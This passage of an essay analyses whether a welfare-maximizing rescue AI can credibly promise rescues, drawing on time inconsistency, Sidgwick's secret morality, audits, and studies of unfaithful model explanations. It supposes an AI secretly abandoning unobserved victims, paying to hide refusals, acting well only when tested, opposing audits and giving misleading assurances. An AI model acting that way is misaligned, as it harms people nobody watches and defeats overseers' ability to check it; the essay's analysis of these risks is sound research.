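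For a rescue that loses 170 QALYs, the AI would break its promise even if everyone relied on it. People who understood this would not rely on it. A maximizer's promise can therefore extend the range of rescues it will make, but only to rescues whose loss is no greater than the value of people's reliance on the promise.

### The best plan and the best act

Economists call a related problem time inconsistency. The best policy to announce beforehand may not be the best one to carry out when the time comes. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates this with houses on a flood plain. Suppose it would be best if nobody built there, but once houses exist, it is worth building dams and levees to protect them. If people believed the government would never build these defenses, they would live elsewhere. But they know it will build them once the houses are up, so they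 move in, and the government builds them.

In their two-period model, people make choices *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the government chooses policies *π*₁ and *π*₂. Social welfare *S* depends on all four, and *x*₁ depends partly on what people expect *π*₂ to be. A government that waits until the second period takes *x*₁ as given and chooses *π*₂ so that

(∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂*π*₂) + ∂*S*/∂*π*₂ = 0

The best plan made in advance has to satisfy a longer condition:

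(∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂*π*₂) + ∂*S*/∂*π*₂ + (∂*x*₁/∂*π*₂)[∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂*x*₁)] = 0

The additional term is the welfare that the later policy creates by changing people's earlier choices. It is zero only if people ignore the later policy when making those choices, or if changing those choices would not affect welfare.

In a rescue service, *x*₁ might be a decision to join a lifeboat crew and *π*₂ the decision whether to save a crew member who gets into trouble. Suppose a promise of rescue persuades people to do dangerous work that is worth 300 QALYs a year to others, and each year one of them needs a rescue that loses 90 QALYs. Keeping the promise yields 210 QALYs a year. But on the day of the accident, that year's work is already done, and leaving the victim avoids the loss of 90 QALYs. If the volunteers foresee this and stay at home, the yield is zero.

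This problem would affect even an AI that never made a mistake. Kydland and Prescott assumed that policymakers knew the size and timing of every effect, and that everyone agreed on the goal. Their policymaker also considers the whole future, yet still does worse than one who follows a good rule. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, found this result surprising because it requires neither a greedy despot nor citizens with conflicting aims. Unlike the case for rules based on human error, this one does not get weaker as models improve.

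This argument supports commitment, but not necessarily rescue. In the flood plain example, the best commitment is to refuse help. An AI that judged each mountain accident separately might rescue every climber whose rescue was worth the cost, even if a firm refusal would have kept more climbers off the mountain. A promise to rescue lifeboat crews makes more sense, because the work it encourages benefits other people. A commitment can also allow for different circumstances. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes a flat rule, such as no flood relief under any circumstances, from a rule that sets out in advance how the response will vary with circumstances. A published limit on the cost of rescues would be a rule of the second kind.

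### Why a good record may not be enough

The AI could also reason that abandoning this year's victim would deter next year's volunteers. It would save 90 QALYs once but put 210 at risk every year. Concern for its reputation can therefore make a maximizer act as if it had committed itself to rescue, provided that the people deciding whether to volunteer next year hear what happened.

Kuipers (2018), in *How Can We Trust a Robot?*, considers what sort of robot could build such a reputation. He takes trust to be a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects another to behave well, and argues that an agent that maximizes its own reward will exploit that vulnerability. His example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners each get one year in jail if both stay silent and three years if both testify. If only one testifies, he goes free and the other gets four years. Each does better by testifying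 whatever the other does, so two selfish prisoners both testify and serve six years in total instead of two.

Kuipers distinguishes this selfish agent from a utilitarian, who cares about everyone's welfare. A welfare maximizer would be an excellent partner in the prisoner's dilemma. It would always stay silent, because silence leads to a total of two or four years in jail, depending on what the partner does, while testifying leads to four or six. But if its testimony would also spare a stranger five years in jail, and its partner stayed silent, the maximizer would testify and let the partner serve four years. The lone sailor is in the partner's position, since the AI may leave her in the water and spend the money on other people's hip replacements.

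Kuipers thinks an agent earns trust by consistently following society's norms. He adds that when self-driving cars share the same ethical knowledge, the behavior of one is evidence about all the others, so a fleet could establish a reputation quickly. A rescue AI with many copies could do the same. However, a maximizer and an agent that always keeps its promises both carry out rescues that require little sacrifice, so the public could not tell from 1,000 such rescues which one it was dealing with.

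An expensive rescue is more informative. Kuipers (2020), in *Perspectives on Ethics of AI*, describes work by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues in which a robot playing a game deliberately makes a "suboptimal" move to show that it means to cooperate. Spending £1.8 million on the miner could be such a signal. But a maximizer that wanted the public's trust would pay for the rescue as long as the public was watching, so its public record can't establish what it would do unobserved.

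### Published rules and inspection

AI companies already publish documents on how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that AI systems need a clear public framework for their behavior as they become more capable and widely used. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out Anthropic's intentions for its Claude models and discuss when to prefer rules to judgment. They think clear rules make a model more predictable, violations easier to identify and manipulation harder, while judgment copes better with unforeseen situations, but "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability."

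They generally favor judgment, but think rules make the most sense when errors would be very serious, when the model's judgment may not be reliable enough, or when people could gain by manipulating a model that lacks firm commitments. The last condition applies well to a rescue service. If the AI makes exceptions when the public is watching, a trapped miner's family has a reason to call a television station before they call the rescue service.

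In Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, the closest thing to what the sailor wants is a hard constraint, a line that Claude should never cross even if it becomes convinced that ethics requires it to. Anthropic reserves these constraints for especially high-stakes behaviors and accepts that fixed rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. A maximizer's developers would need to create this kind of commitment, one that holds even when the model has found a good argument for breaking it. The constitution doesn't show whether people would rely on a maximizer, though, because Anthropic does not ask Claude to maximize welfare.

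Published rules can change. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe 2026) calls OpenAI's Model Spec "a living document," and Askell and colleagues expect to revise theirs in important ways. Such revision is sensible for a new technology, but the rules could change after the sailor leaves port and before she capsizes. Kydland and Prescott point out that once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to deny it a patent so that everyone can use it cheaply. Few people would recommend this, because inventors who expected it would invent less. A rescue service should likewise guarantee that the rule in force when someone sets out will apply until she returns.

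Inspectors can check whether a model follows its rules. Guo and Wolfe describe tests of how closely OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec, and a government could similarly test its rescue AI on 1,000 imaginary emergencies. In the current online version of *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the document and promises to be open about the gaps. In October 2026 the company published a report, listed on its *Alignment* page, on unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and internal use. So inspection finds some misconduct, and companies sometimes publish what they find. But an AI that made exceptions only when nobody was looking would have every reason to follow its rules in any test it recognized.

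The government could also have the decision made before the moment of temptation. Kuipers proposes that robots respond to emergencies with stored rules and examples, and use utilitarian analysis afterwards to improve them. He proposes this because emergencies leave little time to think, but it would also help with credibility. If ministers set a spending limit in advance, the dispatch system could send help automatically up to that limit, and the sailor would not have to guess at the AI's reasoning.

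### Rescuing only the people on camera

If the AI does decide case by case, the chance of publicity can determine whom it rescues. Consider two trapped miners, each of whom would cost £1.8 million to rescue, at a net loss of 90 QALYs. Suppose that refusing to rescue either one would cause public anger, and a loss of 200 QALYs, if the refusal became known. The AI should then rescue a miner only if the chance that a refusal would become known is above 45 percent. It would rescue a miner near a town, where reporters are waiting at the shaft and the chance is 90 percent, but it would leave a prospector alone in a remote valley to die, because the chance there is only 5 percent.

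This looks worse than ordinary favoritism toward identified victims. Even if the AI knew the prospector's name, had his photograph and could hear him begging for help over the radio, it would abandon him if nobody else could hear him. People with few relatives, or in places journalists seldom visit, would have the least protection.

The AI could also influence how visible a case is. Refusing to help the miner near the town has an expected loss of 180 QALYs from reduced trust, so rescuing him at a loss of 90 is better. But if spending £50,000 to keep reporters away cut the chance of discovery to 10 percent, the expected loss from refusing would be only about 23 QALYs, including the £50,000. A strict maximizer would then refuse and pay to hide it, so the argument that was meant to protect the miner would support a cover-up.

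### Sidgwick's secret morality

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, accepted that secrecy could affect whether an act is right. In a passage from *The Methods of Ethics* reprinted in Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*, he concluded that it may be right to do and privately recommend what it would be wrong to advocate openly, and to teach one group what it would be wrong to teach another. He added that, with enough secrecy, it may even be right to do what it would be wrong to recommend to anybody.

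Sidgwick found these conclusions paradoxical. He recognized that most people think an act that would be bad in the open is no better in secret, and he thought utilitarians had strong reasons to encourage that belief. He wrote that the opinion that secrecy can make an act right "should itself be kept comparatively secret." He was partly thinking of exceptions for people of unusual intellect or character, since the public might handle a complicated rule badly. An AI with superhuman knowledge would be an obvious candidate for such an exception. It could tell the public that it always attempts a rescue while privately following a more refined rule.

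Bernard Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism," after the residences of British colonial governors. He objected that a ruling group would follow one morality and teach another to the people it ruled. De Lazari-Radek and Singer still defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, translated into Polish as *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica* (2013). In one of their cases, a deserter faces a mandatory life sentence and begs a general to spare him for the sake of his two small children. Almost nobody knows about the desertion, so the general sends him to work behind the lines and has the records destroyed. They think this decision may be right even though the general could not defend it publicly, since the army would fight less well if it knew that fathers could desert without punishment.

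Secrecy helps the known person in this case. A government that refuses some mountain rescues to discourage recklessness might similarly save a climber secretly if his rescue was worth its direct cost and nobody would imitate him.

In de Lazari-Radek and Singer's hardest case, a surgeon is operating on the brain of a patient whose organs could save four others. The operation is risky, so no one would suspect anything if the patient died. They conclude that killing him would be right if perfect secrecy were certain. But they would never advise a real doctor to do it, even in private, because real doctors can't be certain of secrecy and patients who feared their doctors would avoid hospitals. A lone sailor's death would arouse just as little suspicion, because the AI could say that the search had become hopeless, and often nobody could prove otherwise.

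### Whether a moral rule has to be public

John Rawls and Bernard Gert both held that everyone must be able to know and accept moral principles. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that this rules out secret exceptions by definition. A person can sensibly ask whether she ought to do something that has the best results only if it stays secret, and defining morality as a public code doesn't answer her question. They make much the same objection to Scanlon's contractualism, because it requires people to justify their acts to others.

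Brad Hooker objected to secrecy as a paternalistic deceit that would be wrong even if it maximized the good. He imagined a million people who can understand only very simple rules, and one genius who could do more good by following complicated ones. Hooker thought the genius should follow the simple rules too, except to prevent a disaster. De Lazari-Radek and Singer use that exception against him. They imagine that the million are soldiers whose rule is to hold their positions until ordered to retreat, and that this rule is all that protects their country. The genius correctly sees that his platoon's position is hopeless, and he escapes. When a television crew asks him why he left, an honest answer would destroy the other soldiers' faith in the rule and cause a disaster, so Hooker's own theory seems to require a lie.

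This is a good argument against banning secrecy absolutely, but it does little to justify secrecy by the rescue AI, because much less is at stake in saving 90 QALYs by abandoning a prospector than in saving a country. Hooker's theory could permit the lie in the soldiers' case and still forbid a health service from deceiving the public for a slight gain in welfare.

Hooker (2010), in *Publicity in morality*, answered that moral rules should be suitable for teaching, guiding people's reactions and justifying one's behavior to others. He also pointed out a strange implication of act-consequentialism. Because it judges blame and punishment by their results too, an act might be right even though everyone else would be right to punish it. If the AI abandoned the prospector and the story came out, ministers might do the most good by condemning the decision and switching the AI off, although it had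 made the correct choice. A strict maximizer could accept this without contradiction, but most people would find such a system very hard to live with.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer themselves think that consequentialists should usually be open, and they give five reasons:

- A society works better with a shared code that people can trust.
- Open discussion exposes mistakes, whereas colonial administrators who talked only to one another easily convinced themselves that the empire's interests were best for everybody.
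- Elites tend to find justifications for their own privileges.
- Children have to learn morality in public.
- Most people want those in positions of trust to be honest with them.

The second reason applies strongly to a rescue AI. If it uses the wrong displacement rate, it will refuse rescues it should have made, and outside economists can't correct a rate they have never seen.

If welfare consists in getting what one wants, a person who wants an honest rescue service is worse off when it secretly breaks its promise, even if she never finds out. One refusal saves less than a minute of healthy life per person nationwide, and honesty might easily be worth that much to people. Sidgwick could not have used this argument, because he thought only states of consciousness had value in themselves, and on that view an undiscovered lie harms no one merely by being a lie.

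### Logs, audits and many copies

A maximizer whose only reason to keep its promises is the risk of discovery might still keep them if that risk were high enough. An AI leaves more evidence than a general does, because engineers can log its inputs and decisions, and auditors can rerun the same case. Suppose each secret refusal saves 90 QALYs and has a 1 percent chance of coming to light. A refusal is then a mistake only if exposure would lose more than 9,000 QALYs. If audits raised the chance to 5 percent, the threshold would fall to 1,800, and at 20 percent it would be 450.

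Having many copies is a weaker reason against secret refusals than it may seem, because refusals by more copies make exposure more likely but also save more QALYs. The following figures assume that each refusal has an independent 1 percent chance of discovery and that exposure does the same harm regardless of the number of refusals.

| Secret refusals | Chance that at least one comes out | QALYs saved | Harm from exposure that would cancel the gain |
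|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 90 | 9,000 |
| 10 | 10% | 900 | 9,400 |
| 100 | 63% | 9,000 | 14,200 |
| 300 | 95% | 27,000 | 28,400 |

Once exposure is almost certain, another refusal adds little risk, so a maximizer that had already made 300 would have little reason to stop. Copies strengthen the case for honesty mainly by increasing the harm from exposure. If people learn that one copy abandoned a prospector, they will reasonably assume the others would do the same, as Kuipers expected of cars with shared ethical knowledge. A loss of 14,200 QALYs is about two hours of healthy life per person in a country of 60 million, so a large scandal could plausibly do more harm than that.

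Sidgwick made a similar point about people who reason alike. *Utility, Publicity, and Manipulation* (Piper 1978) quotes his argument that in a society of enlightened utilitarians, nobody could justify a lie that would be harmful if others in the same position also told it, because he would have no grounds for expecting them to act differently. Copies of one model are in almost exactly that situation, so each has to consider what would happen if every copy made the same secret exception. The result may still favor the exception. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that a moral judgment must apply equally to anyone in similar circumstances, but they count secrecy as one of the circumstances, so all the copies could agree to abandon people whom nobody would miss.

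Logs can mislead auditors if the AI estimates a sailor's chance of survival itself, because it can justify refusing a rescue by entering 2 percent instead of 20. Auditors could check whether it gives lower odds to people sailing alone than to similar people whose families are following the voyage. A maximizer that expected discovery to reduce welfare would also have a reason to oppose such audits. Askell and colleagues want Claude to prioritize not undermining human oversight, even when it is confident in its own reasoning. An AI with that priority would not tamper with the logs, provided the priority outweighed its aim of maximizing welfare.

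A rule that an AI follows only when a violation would probably be discovered is therefore weaker than one it follows unconditionally. It protects people least when no one else is around to notice a refusal. It may also become weaker as the AI becomes more capable, because a more capable AI can probably hide its refusals better. The AI's own assurances aren't evidence that it makes no secret exceptions, because an AI that followed Sidgwick's advice would give the same assurances as one that never made any.

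Sidgwick's advice also works badly for an agent whose aim is public. A Victorian philosopher might have kept his utilitarianism to himself, but everyone knows what this AI maximizes, and anyone can work out that it will make secret exceptions when they increase welfare. The sailor may therefore stay at home even if no refusal has ever been discovered. The AI should count that loss when it chooses a general policy. Once she is in the water, however, a secret decision cannot change what the public already believes, so the AI again faces the temptation that Kydland and Prescott described.

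If ten loss-making rescues a year fall under an unconditional rule and two would go unnoticed, following the rule in those two cases loses an extra 180 QALYs. A maximizer could reasonably accept this loss for the sake of everyone who travels or works alone, but only if they can tell that it would rescue them. If the public can't distinguish it from an AI that abandons people in secret, the loss adds no trust, and a strict maximizer would stop making the unnoticed rescues. People who want the promise to cover the prospector would have to build that promise into the system's controls.

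## How to tell a sound argument from a rationalization

The indirect argument starts from total welfare and arrives at roughly what most people already felt, that somebody should rescue the miner. This is convenient for a utilitarian who shares that feeling and would hate to defend leaving him there. A critic may suspect that the utilitarian started with the rescue and worked backwards, choosing trust as the reason because it is so hard to measure.

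If the critic is right, the argument is a rationalization, meaning that the conclusion did not come from it and would stay the same even if the facts changed. The conclusion could still be true, since people sometimes adopt good policies for bad reasons.

### Why the agreement is suspicious

Effective altruists, who study how to do the most good with limited money, call this kind of luck suspicious convergence. Restaurants with good food tend to have good service, but the one with the best food in a city probably doesn't have the best service too. Dozens of others have food that is nearly as good, and one of them probably has better service. Similarly, compassionate policies often increase welfare, but it would be odd if the policy that felt most compassionate also produced the most welfare.

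Agreement between utilitarian reasoning and people's intuitions is less surprising when there are few options or the claim is modest. A utilitarian can say that some costly rescues are worthwhile without claiming much, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if following the rule of rescue exactly as people already feel it also produced the most welfare.

Suspecting a rationalization should change how much we learn from people's endorsement of the argument, though it doesn't refute the argument itself. Suppose we think there is a 30 percent chance that a rescue exception increases welfare. A neutral analyst would endorse the exception 80 percent of the time if it increased welfare and 20 percent of the time if it didn't, so her endorsement should raise our estimate to 63 percent. An analyst who badly wants the miner saved might endorse it 95 percent of the time if it increased welfare and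 90 percent of the time if it didn't, so his endorsement should raise our estimate only to 31 percent.

Some of the agreement between utilitarianism and ordinary morality has an innocent explanation. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick described ordinary morality as "unconsciously Utilitarian." He thought people came to dislike acts that caused pain or alarm, and passed the dislike on to their children. Communities with very harmful morals were also less likely to survive. The rule of rescue could have developed this way, since a fishing village that let its crews drown would soon have struggled to crew its boats.

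However, Sidgwick denied that this process would produce the best possible rules. People's sympathies were narrower than the effects of their actions, and they often blamed the wrong causes for their troubles. A morality could keep a community alive without making it happy, and instincts that were once useful could become harmful when circumstances changed quickly. The national health budget is one such change. Villagers who launched a lifeboat gave up their own time and risked their own lives, whereas a health service that pays for a drill takes care away from other, unidentified patients. On Sidgwick's account, we should therefore expect the rule of rescue to match total welfare only roughly.

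Sidgwick also noticed that people consider many acts useful only because they first judged them right. Psychologists have since found the same tendency in experiments. In one, described in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity* by Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, people read an essay for or against the death penalty. The essays argued only about whether executions were right in themselves and never mentioned their effects. Yet people who read the essay against the death penalty came to think that executions prevented less crime and killed more innocent people. Readers of the other essay moved the opposite way.

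*Motivated Political Reasoning*, a preregistered experiment with 1,500 Americans, also found that moral values influenced factual beliefs, while offering people money to distort their beliefs did not. People may not even see this influence as a fault, since *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* found in three studies that people treated moral considerations as legitimate grounds for believing things the evidence didn't support.

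So a person who finds it unthinkable to leave the miner may sincerely come to believe that a refusal would make people stop going to hospitals. Someone who thinks rescue premiums are unjust will probably have the opposite bias and underestimate the harm refusals do.

### An audit of another argument from trust

Bioethicists have used trust to defend informed consent, the requirement that doctors get a competent adult's informed and voluntary agreement before treating her. They argue that lying to patients or forcing treatment on them damages trust, and that people who don't trust doctors will avoid them, ignore their advice and refuse to take part in research. They conclude that doctors should follow the standard consent requirements. In *Using informed consent to save trust*, Eyal (2012) asked whether this argument supports the requirements people actually accept or only roughly similar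 ones.

He found that the standard requirements often differ from what an argument from trust would support. Competent patients have a right to refuse treatment under these requirements, but some people with paranoid schizophrenia do not. Those patients are unusually distrustful, so an argument from trust would, if anything, give them more control over their treatment. The requirements also oblige doctors to disclose every major risk, although patients might trust a doctor just as much if they could easily look the risks up. And the requirements forbid a nurse to slip a helpful drug into a sleeping patient's drip against his wishes, even if nobody would find out and no trust would be lost.

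Eyal also questioned how far distrust spreads. People trust each other to do particular things, and someone who loses trust in a person for one thing may still trust him for others. Psychology students know that researchers deceive them in experiments, yet they seem to use medical services as much as anyone else.

One of his objections concerns the rescue of a patient who needs treatment now but refuses it for misguided reasons. If her doctors respect her refusal only to preserve public trust, they are abandoning a known person to benefit unidentified future patients, which most people think is wrong. In the miner's case, preserving trust means saving the known person, but only because the public happens to want him rescued. If viewers were angrier about canceled operations than about his death, the same argument would justify leaving him underground.

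Eyal concluded that either the trust argument or common sense about consent needs revising, and perhaps both. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Informed Consent*, he says that trust is most plausible as part of the reason for requiring informed consent.

Trust also leaves parts of the rule of rescue poorly supported. It gives a maximizer little reason to save people whom nobody is watching, like the prospector in the remote valley, or people who are unpopular. Yet most people would probably send a lifeboat for an escaped murderer.

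### Six tests

Anyone who defends a rescue exception by appealing to trust should be able to say whether they estimated the loss of trust before they decided about the rescue. The break-even formula has several unknown quantities, so an official who already wants the rescue can easily find numbers to justify it. His estimate is more believable if he wrote it down before anyone was in danger.

An exception meant to protect trust should also be limited to roughly the cases that affect trust. Simple rules always cover a few cases they don't need to, but a defender should be able to say how much welfare is lost in those cases. Suppose an exception covers ten rescues a year, each with a net loss of 90 QALYs, and only three of them attract any attention. The trust preserved by those three has to make up for the 630 QALYs lost in the seven unnoticed rescues as well as the 270 lost in the three themselves.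 If the defender doesn't care whether it does, he probably has some other reason for wanting the rescues.

Someone who defends rescue exceptions on the grounds of trust should be open to changing his mind when the evidence goes against him. Suppose a careful study finds that refusing rescues has no effect on whether people see their doctors. A defender might respond that the real issue was solidarity, and if solidarity turned out not to matter much either, he might cite the morale of ambulance crews. It is reasonable to have several reasons for a policy, but if trust was one of them, losing that reason should at least reduce the extra amount he is willing to spend on rescues. He can make this easier to check by saying in advance what result would change his view, such as a fall in attendance of less than 0.2 percentage points in the year after a refusal.

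The calculation must include trust lost among people who miss out on prevention. A woman whose screening appointment is canceled to pay for a rescue may lose faith in the service, and she may be the next person who needs rescuing. Sinclair reports an objection by the philosopher Bettina Schöne-Seifert that favoring people at high risk could lead a service to skip early, cheap screening and then treat the same patients later, at greater expense and with more suffering. A defender of rescue exceptions who counts the anger of television viewers but assumes that displaced patients will never find out has chosen the conclusion before doing the calculation.

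A rescue exception can be better than doing nothing and still be a poor way to protect trust. Suppose the miner's rescue loses 90 QALYs on net but preserves trust worth 120, for a gain of 30. A public hearing at which officials explained the refusal might cost £200,000, or about 13 QALYs, and preserve trust worth 80, for a gain of 67. Explanations may work because people's reactions depend partly on how someone describes the choice. Sinclair cites research by Karen Jenni and George Loewenstein, who think concern for identified victims comes largely from seeing them as a tiny group whose members will all die without help. They point out that the choice of group is often a matter of framing. Officials could therefore try describing the miner as one of the thousands of people who need the service's help that year.

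Eyal observes that doctors need patients' trust only because we have already decided not to force treatment on patients. A strict maximizer would have to consider the uglier alternative of making check-ups compulsory, because distrust does less harm when nobody can stay away. Most defenders of rescue exceptions never consider this, which suggests that they accept some limits on pursuing welfare that they don't derive from welfare.

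Finally, officials should be able to give their reason in public. They could easily tell a press conference that they will pay up to £2 million to rescue anyone trapped underground because people need to know that help will come, but it would be harder to say that they are saving this man because the public would make a fuss. Openness can reduce trust, though. Eyal mentions that people have trusted humanitarian organizations less after the organizations released stories about their own failings. An embarrassing reason may therefore still be true, but an exception meant to build trust is weakly justified if it works only while the public misunderstands it.

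### If the public is prejudiced

Public reactions can reflect prejudice. Suppose two men are trapped in separate mines, and each rescue would lose 90 QALYs on net before counting any effect on trust. One is a handsome local man with a young family, and refusing to save him would lose 150 QALYs through reduced trust. The other is a migrant from an unpopular minority, and refusing to save him would lose 40. A maximizer that relied on the indirect argument would save the first man and abandon the second.

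The trust argument could also deny the migrant a rescue that would be justified without any exception. If rescuing him would gain 10 QALYs on net, but voters resented the spending enough to cause a loss of 15, the maximizer should leave him there. Eyal notes that atheists may be the most distrusted minority in America, yet it is permissible for hospitals to hire openly atheist doctors even if doing so lowers patients' trust. Most people would say the same about rescuing the migrant. If public distrust doesn't justify abandoning him, a defender of the argument has to explain why it justifies paying extra to rescue the local man.

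Many moral theories let a defender ignore reactions that come from prejudice, but a welfare maximizer has to count them, because a bigot who boycotts the clinic gets just as ill as anyone else. The defender might say instead that institutions should aim to deserve trust, whether or not they get it. Eyal replies that this does nothing about the harm done by actual distrust, which was the reason for worrying about trust.

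Excluding unreasonable reactions would also undermine the case for rescuing the miner. If being identified gives a victim no stronger moral claim, as Rulli and Millum argue, then the public's special anger on the miner's behalf has no better moral basis than its preference for handsome people, though it is much less hateful. A maximizer that discounts reactions for lacking a moral basis has to discount both, and the rescue exception then loses most of its support.

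The maximizer can count the trust of the people it would discriminate against. In a population of a million with a minority of 100,000, suppose that treating all victims equally drives 0.2 percent of the majority away from the health service, or 1,800 people. Favoring majority victims drives away 3 percent of the minority, or 3,000 people, so equal treatment does less harm. But if the minority has only 10,000 members, favoritism drives away 300 of them, while equal treatment drives away 1,980 people from the majority. Counting the minority's trust therefore protects large minorities better than small ones, which may need the protection more.

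A welfare-maximizing AI can also argue that giving in to prejudice encourages more of it, and that officials allowed to accommodate prejudice will mostly accommodate their own. These are good reasons for a firm rule of equal treatment, at least while the people or machines applying it make mistakes. But they depend on the facts, and an accurate AI in a society with stable prejudices might calculate that discrimination produced slightly more welfare. Its designers could forbid it to discriminate regardless of the calculation, and they should, but they would be imposing a principle of equality that the AI's own standard of maximizing welfare does not support.

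### Miners, a rare disease and a viral appeal

The six tests give different results for a mine accident, a very expensive drug for a rare disease, and a sick child whose parents' appeal has spread online.

| Test | Trapped miners | Rare-disease drug | Child with a viral appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could officials estimate the trust effect first? | Yes, when they set a limit | Yes, during the assessment | Hardly, once the campaign has begun |
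| Does the exception end where the effect ends? | Roughly | No | Only if identical children are refused |
| Could contrary evidence remove it? | In principle, but refusals are very rare | Yes | Not in time |
| Is much trust at risk among other patients? | Probably little per rescue | More, as costs recur | Yes, among families in the same position |
| Is there a cheaper remedy? | Perhaps a capped attempt | Explanation and bargaining over price | An independent panel |
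| Can officials state the reason publicly? | Yes | Yes, if trust is the reason | No |

For trapped miners, the argument is sound if it supports a published spending limit somewhat above the ordinary one. Mine accidents are rare and nearly always make the news, so a general rule would spend little on rescues that nobody notices. The rule would also cover older miners, whom Sinclair thinks people would still want to rescue. If the rescued man has five healthy years left instead of 30, the net loss from a £1.8 million rescue rises from 90 QALYs to 115, a modest sacrifice for a rule that everyone can understand. The evidence is weak because governments almost never refuse such rescues, so nobody knows what a refusal would do. That uncertainty is a reason to keep the limit only modestly above the ordinary one. An official who promises to spend whatever it takes can't be relying on an estimate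 of lost trust, because any estimate would imply a spending limit.

The trust argument usually fails for rare-disease drugs. If a drug costs £300,000 a year per patient and gives each of 200 patients half a QALY annually, the health service would spend £60 million a year and displace 4,000 QALYs to gain 100. If each person who loses trust and stays away from care loses 0.05 QALY, funding the drug would have to prevent 78,000 people from doing so every year to make up the difference. That is hard to believe when most people have never heard of the disease. Researchers could test it by looking for a drop in screening attendance after NICE publishes a draft refusal of such a drug, as it often does. A defender who cites trust but doesn't want to see those figures is probably moved by sympathy, or by the thought that it is unfair to abandon people because their disease is rare. Fairness may be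 a good reason to fund the drug, but a strict maximizer can't use it. The trust argument has a better chance with a treatment like Strimvelis, which so few children need that the total loss is small.

The argument for treating the child with the viral appeal fails most clearly, even though refusing her would probably cause the most anger. Suppose her treatment would lose 90 QALYs on net and refusing it would lose 200 through damaged trust. Paying for it looks sensible only if one ignores the 40 other children who have the same illness but no video. Treating all of them as well would bring the net loss to 3,690 QALYs, while treating only her would give their parents good reason to be furious and to make videos of their own.

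A maximizer might still calculate that paying for the girl was worth it at the time. But it could hardly announce that it paid because four million people had watched her video. It would have to say that her need was exceptional, which would be false if 40 other children had the same need. A fair policy would send her case to the same panel as everyone else's and pay for her only if it would also pay for the other 40.

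### Whether an AI's stated reason is its real one

We can test an AI's explanation of a rescue decision by rerunning the decision with a different victim, which we can't do with a government minister. Results from this kind of test are a reason not to take an AI's explanations at face value. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven models pairs of job, loan and university applications that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's sex or religion. They looked for differences that changed a model's decisions but that the model seldom cited as a factor in its written reasoning.

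Two loan applications had identical finances and differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing debts that were too high for the applicant's income, and approved the other, citing creditworthiness that outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When changing the religion reversed a decision, it cited religion in only 12.4 percent of its responses.

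Most of the hidden effects in hiring were about as small, at 3 to 5 points, and models openly cited many of the other factors that influenced them. But the loan example closely resembles what a critic of the indirect argument fears. An AI moved by a victim's face could write that refusing to help would badly damage trust, then write that the public would understand a refusal when the victim is less appealing.

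Noble language is also a poor guide to whether an argument is sound. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 answers from 13 models to six moral dilemmas, including one about a man who steals an overpriced drug to save his dying wife. Other models then graded the reasoning on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six-stage scale, which runs from fear of punishment to universal principles. About 86 percent of the answers reached the top two stages, compared with about 20 percent for people. The models' choices were broadly consistent with their reasons, but some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often gave lofty reasons for choices that fitted a lower stage better. Because so many answers appeal to high principle, the appeal is weak evidence of how a model decided.

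Models do have some ability to report what drives them. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and a smaller version to make choices on behalf of 100 imaginary people, each with random preferences. One person might care a lot about a condo's ceiling height and dislike natural light. The models learned these preferences from examples of choices and never saw them stated. The weights they reported giving each feature had a correlation of about 0.5 with the weights their choices revealed. Further training on accurate reports raised this to about 0.75 and also improved their reports about preferences they already had.

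A correlation of 0.5 means that the reported weights accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the real ones, and 0.75 means a little over half. Such reports would be useful to an auditor but not enough to rely on. These models are also old, and newer ones may give better explanations. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which models trained to reason at length gave substantially more faithful explanations than other models. But that study used only one kind of misleading hint, and faithfulness varied with the task as well as the model.

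Asking another AI to judge the explanation may not help much. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), which examined explanations of denied requests, found that model judges did little better than chance at telling whether an explanation was correct. Changing the facts and seeing whether the answer changes is more informative. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has models propose a change to the input that would reverse their answer, then checks whether it does. *Position* (2026) describes a similar check that alters whatever the model treated as decisive in its reasoning, and suggests that developers could also use the check to train models to reason more faithfully.

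The test of contrary evidence is much easier to apply to an AI than to a politician. Suppose a rescue AI says that it would save the miner because refusing would lose 200 QALYs through reduced trust, while the rescue would lose only 90. Auditors could give it the same case with the loss from reduced trust set at 20. If it still chose the rescue in 95 of 100 trials, the loss of trust would not explain its decision. They could then keep that loss at 200 and change the miner's age, accent or photograph, which should make no difference if his life expectancy stays the same.

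An AI could pass both checks and still be biased if it estimated the loss of trust itself, because its sympathy for the victim could influence the estimate. A separate system should make that estimate from the type of accident and the likely publicity, without seeing the victim's name or face. This would keep the AI from adding its own prejudices to the estimate, though the public's prejudices would still affect it because the likely publicity depends on them.
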